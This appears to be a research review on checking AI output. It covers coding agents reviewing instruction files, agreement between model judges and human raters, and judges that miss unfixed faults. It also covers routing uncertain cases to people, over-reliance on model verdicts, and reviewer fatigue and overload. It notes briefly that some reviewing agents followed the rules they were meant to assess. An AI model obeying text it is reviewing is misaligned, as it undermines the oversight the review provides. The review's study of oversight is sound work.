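
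| Agent and model | Human concerns recovered |
|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |
| All three combined | 6.9% |

The agents raised none of the 38 concerns about references to things that never existed in the project. In one case, OpenCode praised a file for its correct folder structure even though the file mentioned a directory that did not exist. The agents raised only one of the 146 concerns about instructions too trivial to include.

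In the reviews already on these pull requests, 24.6% of people's comments were about missing content, compared with 5.4% of automated reviewers' comments. For formatting, the figures were 2.8% for people and 19.0% for automated reviewers. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier studies, in which people were the ones who left things out. The difference is probably because CriticGPT's contractors reviewed unfamiliar code, while many of the people reviewing these pull requests worked on the project and knew what its agents needed to be told.

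Yang and colleagues call the agents "structurally blind" to such concerns, but their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters long, so it missed some concerns because it wrote so little. The agents may also have treated the file under review as instructions, and the researchers report cases where an agent followed the rules it was supposed to assess.

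One of their examples of fabrication is also doubtful. A human reviewer had confirmed that Java 21 was the latest version with long-term support, but Codex and Claude both named Java 25, which became a long-term support version in September 2025. If the pull request was written before then, the models were applying later knowledge to an old file, not inventing a version.

Developers report similar gaps in ordinary code review. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that automated comments were incomplete at least half the time. For incorrect comments, 32% blamed missing project knowledge and 28% blamed code and documentation outside the pull request. To improve precision, 55% used project- or team-specific instructions, which give the model some of what a colleague would already know.

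### Reviews of research papers

Models come closer to human reviewers on research papers, where much of the relevant information is in the text. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 with human reviews of 20 computer architecture submissions. The model raised most of the points the human reviewers had raised, and was more likely to raise those they considered major. It also raised many points they had not. It tended to raise more false alarms on papers where it matched more of the human comments. On four of the 20 papers, fewer than half of its comments matched a human one.

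The study counts every unmatched comment as a false alarm. The model's measured precision would therefore fall if it reported a real flaw that the human reviewers had missed, even though an author would want a second reviewer to catch such flaws. To measure precision properly, an expert would have to check the unmatched comments against the paper.

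## Human raters and model judges compared

An expert can check a critique against the text because it describes a fault, but a rating, such as a score of 4 out of 10 or a choice between two drafts, comes without a reason. Researchers therefore usually assess raters by comparing their ratings with other ratings.

A judge's consistency, its agreement with other raters and its accuracy are separate properties. Suppose a model judge that always picks the longer text compares two accounts of the Great Fire, a short one with the right dates and a longer one in which the fire wrongly lasts two weeks. The judge will pick the wrong account every time, and a second judge with the same habit will always agree with it. Inconsistency does imply some error, because if one account is better, a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong some of the time.

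### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who call most outputs good will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Suppose two raters agree on 90% of outputs, and each calls 85% of all outputs good. If they answered at random in those proportions, both would say "good" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of outputs and both would say "bad" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 74.5%, and κ is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If each rater called only half of the outputs good, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

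A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses, such as a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works with any number of raters. Many studies instead report a correlation, which measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together but not whether one rater is stricter.

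These corrections can make good agreement look poor when nearly all the outputs deserve the same verdict. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three law students checked whether a model's legal analyses contained each of four required steps. The students agreed 97% of the time, but κ was only 0.14 because almost every analysis contained every step, which made chance agreement very high.

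### The same verdict twice

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict. A judge that chose answer A 40 times, answer B eight times and a tie twice would have a flip rate of 20%. The flip rate averaged 13.6% over 29 tasks, so the judges gave their most common verdict in about 86% of runs. The two models' most common verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 tasks (76%, κ = 0.51).

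The judges changed their verdict in only 2.9% of runs on 14 of the tasks, but in 23.6% of runs on the other 15. Yagubyan had deliberately chosen answers of similar quality, which the judges gave average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when rating them separately. Switching between two equally good answers is hardly a mistake, and judges would probably be more consistent on pairs with a clear winner. No people rated the same pairs, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have been more consistent.

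Some of the instability came from the set-up. With the temperature at zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning changed the winner in 5 of 20 cases. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of the 29 tasks, although it had written one answer in each pair and may partly have been favouring its own.

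Running a judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict removes some of this noise. On average, 11 runs were enough to match the judge's majority verdict over all 50 runs with 95% probability, though that verdict may itself be wrong.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared models' consistency with their agreement with human ratings. Nine people and two small open models, Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each model scored every answer three times. Llama gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen), and Llama's were 23 points too high on average.

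This is weak evidence about current judges, because both models are small and old, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than any model now in ordinary use. The nine people also agreed with one another almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967. That is unusually high for open-ended scoring on a 100-point scale, and raters in other studies agree far less.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

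Raina and colleagues used much stronger model judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The three law students and the three model judges then rated how comprehensively GPT-5.4 had dealt with each step of the legal test, with the court's own reasoning for comparison.

The model judges agreed with one another more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, from 0.16 for Claude to 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share their own scoring pattern and cannot replace human raters.

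The difference in agreement is smaller than it looks from the two alphas. The students' scores clustered near the top of the scale and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so their alpha is low for the same reason as the κ of 0.14. On conciseness, the judges agreed with one another no better than the students did (0.08 against 0.11).

Noise in the human scores also limits how closely any judge could match them. As a rough calculation, if a single student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. Even a judge that scored every analysis exactly at its true quality would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 looks less poor against that limit. The study also has only 22 cases. The judges were still good enough to rank the three ways of prompting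 GPT-5.4, since they put them in the same order as the students did.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that separates the kinds of agreement more carefully. It used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people and five model judges, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

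| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality (meeting checkable requirements) | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On language and hallucinations, model judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. But their agreement with people was only 58% as high as agreement between people on language and 66% as high on hallucinations, compared with 88% on task quality. The same judges and the same people rated the same answers on all three criteria, so the difference must come from the criterion.

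Mukherjee and colleagues call the first two criteria subjective. The label fits language better than hallucinations, since whether an answer contains an invented fact is not a matter of taste. Perhaps the important difference is whether a rater can judge a criterion from the request and the answer alone. A rater can see that an answer ignores a requirement, but needs outside knowledge to recognise an invented fact.

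The table compares individuals with individuals because an average of three people's ratings contains less noise than one person's and is easier to match. Comparing the judges with that average would have raised the correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519 and made the judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another.

### Adding more judges

Averaging several judges' scores reduces noise but not a bias that they share. To see whether more judges would close the gap with people, Mukherjee and colleagues set one person aside and compared that person, and groups of judges, with the average of the other two people. They converted each correlation r into an angle:

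**angle = arccos |r|**

The angle is 0° for a perfect correlation and 90° for none, so smaller is better.

| Criterion | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Estimated limit | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |

On task quality, two model judges together tracked the other human raters better than a third human rater did. On the other criteria, even five model judges together did worse than one person, and each added judge helped less than the one before. The researchers infer that no number of these judges would match one person, but they extrapolated that limit from five judges, and for hallucinations it is less than one degree short of the human level.

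In a second test, on health advice, fourteen newer models, including GPT-5.5, chose the better of two answers. Their agreement (κ) was 0.445 with each other but only 0.128 with people. The human labels came from a merged pool, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects disagreement among the people. In the first test, the gap was widest in Bengali and almost absent in Telugu.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because when two judges give opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) use disagreement only to discard weak judges before experts spend time on the rest. One of their five judges, scoring a model that coaches students in dental hygiene, reported hallucinations that the other four did not find. The researchers recognise that judges can share a bias and that only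 independent expert grading can show whether the judges' scores follow expert opinion.

### Where judges match people

Some judges agree with people much more closely. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini's grades correlated at 0.76 with the average grade from human reviewers who graded blind, and κ was 0.60 for whether a solution passed. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which tests models' explanations of how parts of a neural network work, weighted κ between judges and people was 0.75 for the quality of the description and 0.86 for accuracy on the task. Judges were less reliable on whether the plan for testing an explanation was sound, and people also agreed less with each other about that.

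Both *BenGER* and the human rights study concern law, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. Model judges did best where the grading scheme specified what to look for. Within *BenGER*, agreement was highest on structured criteria and lowest on presentation and form. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted κ between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. A single agreement figure can therefore hide criteria on which a model judge barely agrees with human raters.

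It is also easier to agree on which solutions are better when some are excellent and others fail than when nearly all are good, as they were in the human rights study. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) deliberately sampled replies with widely varying scores and warns that this raises its agreement figures. Even so, the correlation between judges and people for single replies ranged from 0.60 for how guarded a reply was to 0.14 for how deferential it was. Averaging all of a model's replies improved agreement considerably, so a judge may rank models well but still score individual replies unreliably.

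The most worrying finding in *BenGER* for reviewing model output is that agreement fell when a model had written the solution. The correlation on whether the result was correct dropped from 0.76 for human-written solutions to 0.62 for model-written ones. *BenGER* also tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human grader, using one expert's grades as the standard. It passed on human-written solutions but failed on model-written ones.

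*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) takes a more favourable view of model judges, citing earlier research as evidence that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other, even on subjective matters. Its main example is a 2023 study in which GPT-4 matched the consensus of human raters on general chat more closely than individual raters did. General chat may be easier for models to judge than culturally specific questions in Indian languages.

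Some claims of human-level agreement also rest on an uneven comparison. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with three human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, and calls human agreement the practical ceiling for a judge. But it correlates the judge's scores with the raters' consensus, while correlating individual raters' scores with one another. Mukherjee and colleagues showed that this favours the judge, and that a judge can exceed the ceiling without being better than a person.

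### Disagreement and bias among people

All these studies treat human ratings as the standard, but people disagree and make systematic mistakes too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark whether model outputs contained each of ten kinds of error, such as false claims, repetition or an unreasonable refusal to answer. Agreement, on another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, which are harder to spot.

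A separate group of crowdworkers gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered these scores the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. A model trained on such scores would learn that giving no answer is worse than giving a wrong one.

Raters also had trouble judging different faults separately. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an output that a model had written for another request. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. They had probably formed a bad impression of the whole answer, which led them to see more errors.

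To test the effect of confident wording, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Since the instructions might also have changed how many errors the models made, the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the text sounded confident. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious outputs were shorter and claimed less, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious outputs contained more.

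Confidence and rated quality correlated at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show which causes which, because better answers may also sound more confident. Their own checks were not blind or independent. The models date from 2023, but better models would not necessarily remove the weakness, because it is in the readers. More recently, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* concludes that users' evaluations of a model reflect what they expected of it more than how well it performed. A reviewer who has heard that a model is excellent may therefore overrate its account of the Great Fire before checking any of the dates.

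Not all human disagreement is error. When two reviewers simply prefer different styles, a judge that matched their average might satisfy neither.

### Can a judge recognise a successful correction?

Researchers can plant a fault in an answer to get a standard that does not depend on anyone's rating. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, uses this method to test whether judges recognise revisions that fix the fault. The study started with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult requests, mostly in programming and maths. Gemini 3 Flash then corrupted each answer in four ways, by swapping cause and effect, replacing a name or number, reversing a logical condition, or leaving out a crucial detail. In one example, a database command to delete inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account.

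Gemini also wrote feedback on each fault in the short, casual style of a hurried user. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised the corrupted answers with and without this feedback. For a more realistic test, the researchers took 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real chats. They kept only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, and excluded personal preferences such as a request to make a recipe vegan.

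A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the problem. By this measure, feedback raised the large model's repair rate from 86.3% to 95.6% for planted faults and from 70% to 89% in real chats. Telling the model only that something was wrong also helped, but less than giving it the solution.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared the two revisions of each answer without seeing the feedback. In the real chats, it preferred the large model's revision made without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one made with feedback 32.5% of the time; the rest were ties. Gemini may have been right, because both revisions may have fixed the fault and the one made without feedback may have been better in other ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault and the other had not.

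| Answers and reviser | Cases | Judge chose the fixed revision | Judge chose the unfixed revision | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, large model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted faults, small model | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real chats, large model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real chats, small model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

In the real chats, the judge chose the fixed revision only 34–54% of the time. Yet when it compared an original answer with its corrupted version, it chose the original in 96.6–99.4% of cases, so it could detect the fault when nothing else differed. Two revisions differ in many ways, and those made without feedback contained more changes to style and fewer to content. The judge seems to have chosen revisions for their style and missed the faults that remained in them.

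The researchers also suspect that a model struggles to judge faults it cannot fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the fixed version 87.7% of the time for faults it could repair without help, and 72.2% for faults it could repair only with feedback. This fits their explanation, but some faults may be harder both to fix and to notice. Their explanation would also account for the judge doing better on the small model's revisions, since many faults that Qwen3-8B could not fix were easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

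The figures for real chats are much less certain than those for planted faults. A model labelled which revisions had fixed the problem, and when people checked samples of its labels, agreement (κ) was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real chats. The table magnifies this problem because it includes only cases where the two revisions got different labels, and one wrong label can put a case there by mistake. Some of the judge's apparent errors in real chats may therefore be correct choices. The labels for planted faults are more reliable, but the repair rates there depend on simulated feedback, written by a model that was given the fault.

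Nobody checked the judge's choices against human ones. In a small trial, people found the task very hard because the answers were long and covered many specialist subjects. The study therefore shows that a strong judge can overlook a fault in a polished answer, but not that a person would have chosen better. The user who wrote the complaint would at least have known what to look for, whereas the judge had to compare the revisions without seeing the complaint.

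## Dividing the work between people and automated review

People and models often make different mistakes when they check the same output. Combining their verdicts can be more accurate than relying on the better of the two, but only if their mistakes differ and there is a way to tell which verdict to trust in each case.

Suppose a model and a person each check 100 claims about the Great Fire of London. The model judges 88 correctly and the person 75. If the person is also wrong about the 12 claims the model gets wrong, no way of choosing between their verdicts can get more than 88 right. If the person is right about 8 of those 12, a perfect choice would get 96 right. Choosing at random would get only about 82 right, fewer than the model alone.

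The model's own confidence may be a good enough guide. In confidence-based routing, a program accepts the model's verdict when its confidence is high and asks a person when it is low. The result is

**accuracy with routing = model's overall accuracy + s × (h − m)**

where s is the share of cases that go to people, and h and m are the people's and the model's accuracy on those cases. People can be worse overall and still help, as long as they are better on the cases they receive.

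### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, wrote for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority of three labels as correct.

The automated rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format and took the most common verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, so 24 out of 40 would be 60%. The rater was right more often when its confidence was higher, which is necessary for routing work by confidence.

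The human raters were 475 crowdworkers not selected for fact-checking skill. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The table gives the results of majority votes, which averaged five or six people per sentence.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% |
| The model alone | 87.7% |
| The model, with people deciding the 280 least certain cases | 89.3% |
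| The same, with people also seeing the model's evidence | 91.3% |

The paper's appendix gives the accuracy of people alone as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which is still below the model's. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Routing those sentences to people therefore adds 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, which accounts for the full increase from 87.7% to 89.3%.

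People added about 30 correct verdicts. At the crowdworkers' average speed, rating the 280 sentences would have taken about 60 hours, or two hours for each extra correct verdict. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences. A range of other thresholds below 74% also beat the model alone. The model is now old, and people might outperform a newer one in fewer cases.

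### What to show the reviewer

A reviewer who receives an uncertain case could judge it without help or see some of the model's work. Jain and colleagues compared ten conditions, each with its own group of about 72 people. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the model's output, and one saw a "debate" between two outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

The researchers were looking for over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong advice when the person would have done better alone. They therefore measured accuracy separately for sentences the model judged correctly and sentences it judged incorrectly. The table shows results for the main displays on the 280 uncertain sentences. "No clear change" means that the difference from unassisted raters could easily be due to chance.

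| What the raters saw | Their accuracy when the model was right | Their accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Rose to 79.3% | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Rose | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Rose | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Rose | Fell |
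| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Rose to 84% | Fell |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the model's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence score followed the model too readily. Their losses when it was wrong largely offset their gains when it was right. Neither the display's warning that the verdict could be incorrect nor an accuracy bonus that doubled their hourly pay prevented this over-reliance.

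Showing the search results and selected quotations raised overall accuracy on these sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. This may work because the quotations can be sound even when the model's conclusion from them is wrong. For a disputed date in the Great Fire draft, a reviewer would see passages from historical sources but not the model's conclusion about the date.

The case for showing only the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. That display was the only one with a clear overall benefit (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine displays with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, the chance of at least one result this clear would be nearly one in five. Showing only the evidence was also not clearly better than most of the other displays. Raters took longer over each sentence with every kind of help.

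A later round of tests used the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice. Their unassisted accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3% with unassisted people, but showing them evidence added almost nothing (90.5%). The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

This also casts doubt on how much the evidence contributed to the 91.3%. People from the earlier rounds could take part in that test. Individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences was 75.1% with evidence, hardly better than the 74.1% that practised raters later achieved without it. Practice may explain much of the rise from 89.3%. The benefit of routing is better established, because it appeared with both less and more practised raters.

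### How often combinations succeed

Most combinations of people and AI do not beat the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing, so only some resembled reviewing a model's text.

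The researchers put the results on a common scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
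| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |

AI helped people, but when the AI alone did better than the person alone, involving a person usually made the result worse. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In one experiment, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%.

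The DeepMind result fits this pattern. The model was better overall, but routing gave people only the cases on which they were better. Only three of the 106 experiments tried something similar by assigning separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. Confidence scores and explanations made no clear difference across the experiments.

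The average loss may depend on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, still found a loss when they repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons could be used to measure that shortfall, because most studies had not tested the AI alone.

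In the newer analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports dividing the work, but the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways. The analysis also used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that the 2024 analysis provides little evidence about people who have had a chance to learn. They re-examined its 74 papers and found that the typical study had a single session with no practice and never told participants the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. When participants saw the AI's explanations but didn't learn the right answers, the human and AI together did worse than the better of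 the two alone (−0.31). When participants got both explanations and right answers, the combination tended to do better (+0.3), though the uncertainty range includes zero.

None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes. But it is plausible that people can learn when to distrust an explanation only by finding out when it was wrong. Practice alone was not enough for the DeepMind raters, who did worse with the fullest display even after they had become better at the task.

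### More output than people can review

These experiments gave each person a manageable number of cases, but in ordinary work AI can also increase the number of outputs that need review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer within a year.

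By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many changes as in early 2025. Because more people were also contributing code, the total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The median change had also grown, from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of code changes | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
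| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, but the pattern suggests that people had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and that the extra changes were handled in other ways. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total volume grew to 3.1 times its original level, so the number of such changes rose roughly ninefold.

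This did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed stable, and developers who submitted AI-written changes did not go on to submit disproportionately many bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets, so other companies may not see the same growth in output.

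Studies of open-source projects differ on how often people review changes made with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. In repositories for AI research and development, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use. The rate for changes with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

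### Fatigue and the form of feedback

A person's accuracy can also fall during a session. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants judging news fragments recognised 71.2% of the fakes in their first ten items and 60.9% in items 21 to 30. The paper calls this result exploratory because it does not account for differences between participants or for dropouts. Still, a reviewer might have to check more than 30 claims in one long report.

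Reviewers may not notice that their attention has slipped. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people overseeing an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a defect with no visible failure. Participants who missed one were often highly confident. Overall, participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest an obvious error makes people more careful only briefly.

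*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) proposes a router that adjusts a person's expected accuracy according to how many cases they have handled. Late in a shift, it could send the model a borderline case that it would have sent to a fresh reviewer. The tests simulated people with assumed patterns of fatigue, so they do not show how quickly real reviewers tire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends three untested measures: rotating people between tasks, keeping those who benefit from an approval out of the review, and dropping targets that reward volume.

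The form of feedback affects how much effort each case takes. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, had people check AI-written descriptions of short video clips. Each person used one of four methods throughout. If a description said that a man was slicing an apple but the clip showed a woman, a participant would answer "no", select "man" as wrong, replace "man" with "woman", or write a correction in their own words, depending on their method.

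The researchers then trained models on the feedback. The most accurate models came from free text and word-level corrections, but yes/no answers also worked well and took much less human effort. According to the University of Florida's *Keeping humans in the loop*, participants got tired when giving the richer feedback, and performance dropped over time. In an earlier study, people also found correcting summaries by chat more tiring than editing the text directly. A reviewer with hundreds of short outputs may therefore do better to give yes/no answers for most of them and save detailed corrections for the ones that matter most. This is an inference from research on video descriptions, which are much simpler to check than a long essay.

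### Which outputs to send to a person

Outputs on which the automated reviewer is uncertain should go to a person if people do better on them. A developer can check this on a sample with known answers before setting a threshold. If people do worse, h − m in the formula is negative and routing these outputs to them lowers accuracy.

The amount of human work also depends on how well the program picks out likely errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

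People should also check a random sample of the outputs that the model is confident about. In the DeepMind test, the model was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only 111 of them were among the 280 that went to people. Under routing, no person would have seen the other 125 errors, more than half the total. A small sample would catch few of them, since they made up only about 8% of the confident cases, but it would show how common they were. It would also show when the threshold needs to change because the model or the reviewers have improved.

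Some outputs need human review no matter how confident the model is, because its confidence does not account for information it was not given. These include instruction files for a team's own project, where coding agents missed most of the concerns people had, and texts whose style has to suit a particular reader.

The cost of an error matters as well as its probability. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses an example in which looking up one line of a draft takes 3 minutes and an error that escapes costs 10 hours. Nine lookups take 27 minutes, so checking all nine lines is worthwhile if the chance that the draft contains an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. In general, review pays if

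**chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an escaped error > cost of checking**

so a reviewer who catches half of the errors should check only when the chance is above 9%. A low estimate of the error rate can therefore lead to too little checking. The paper tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. When its prompt gave an error rate of 3% and the true rate was 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft than when it had the true rate. People may respond differently, but they too need a realistic estimate of how often the model is wrong.

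People should receive only as many outputs as they can read carefully. If a team can properly review 50 outputs a day, sending it 100 may just produce more approvals without comment. The team should instead receive the 50 for which its review is likely to prevent the most harm, with the rest left to automated review. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which code changes can go ahead without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer examine.
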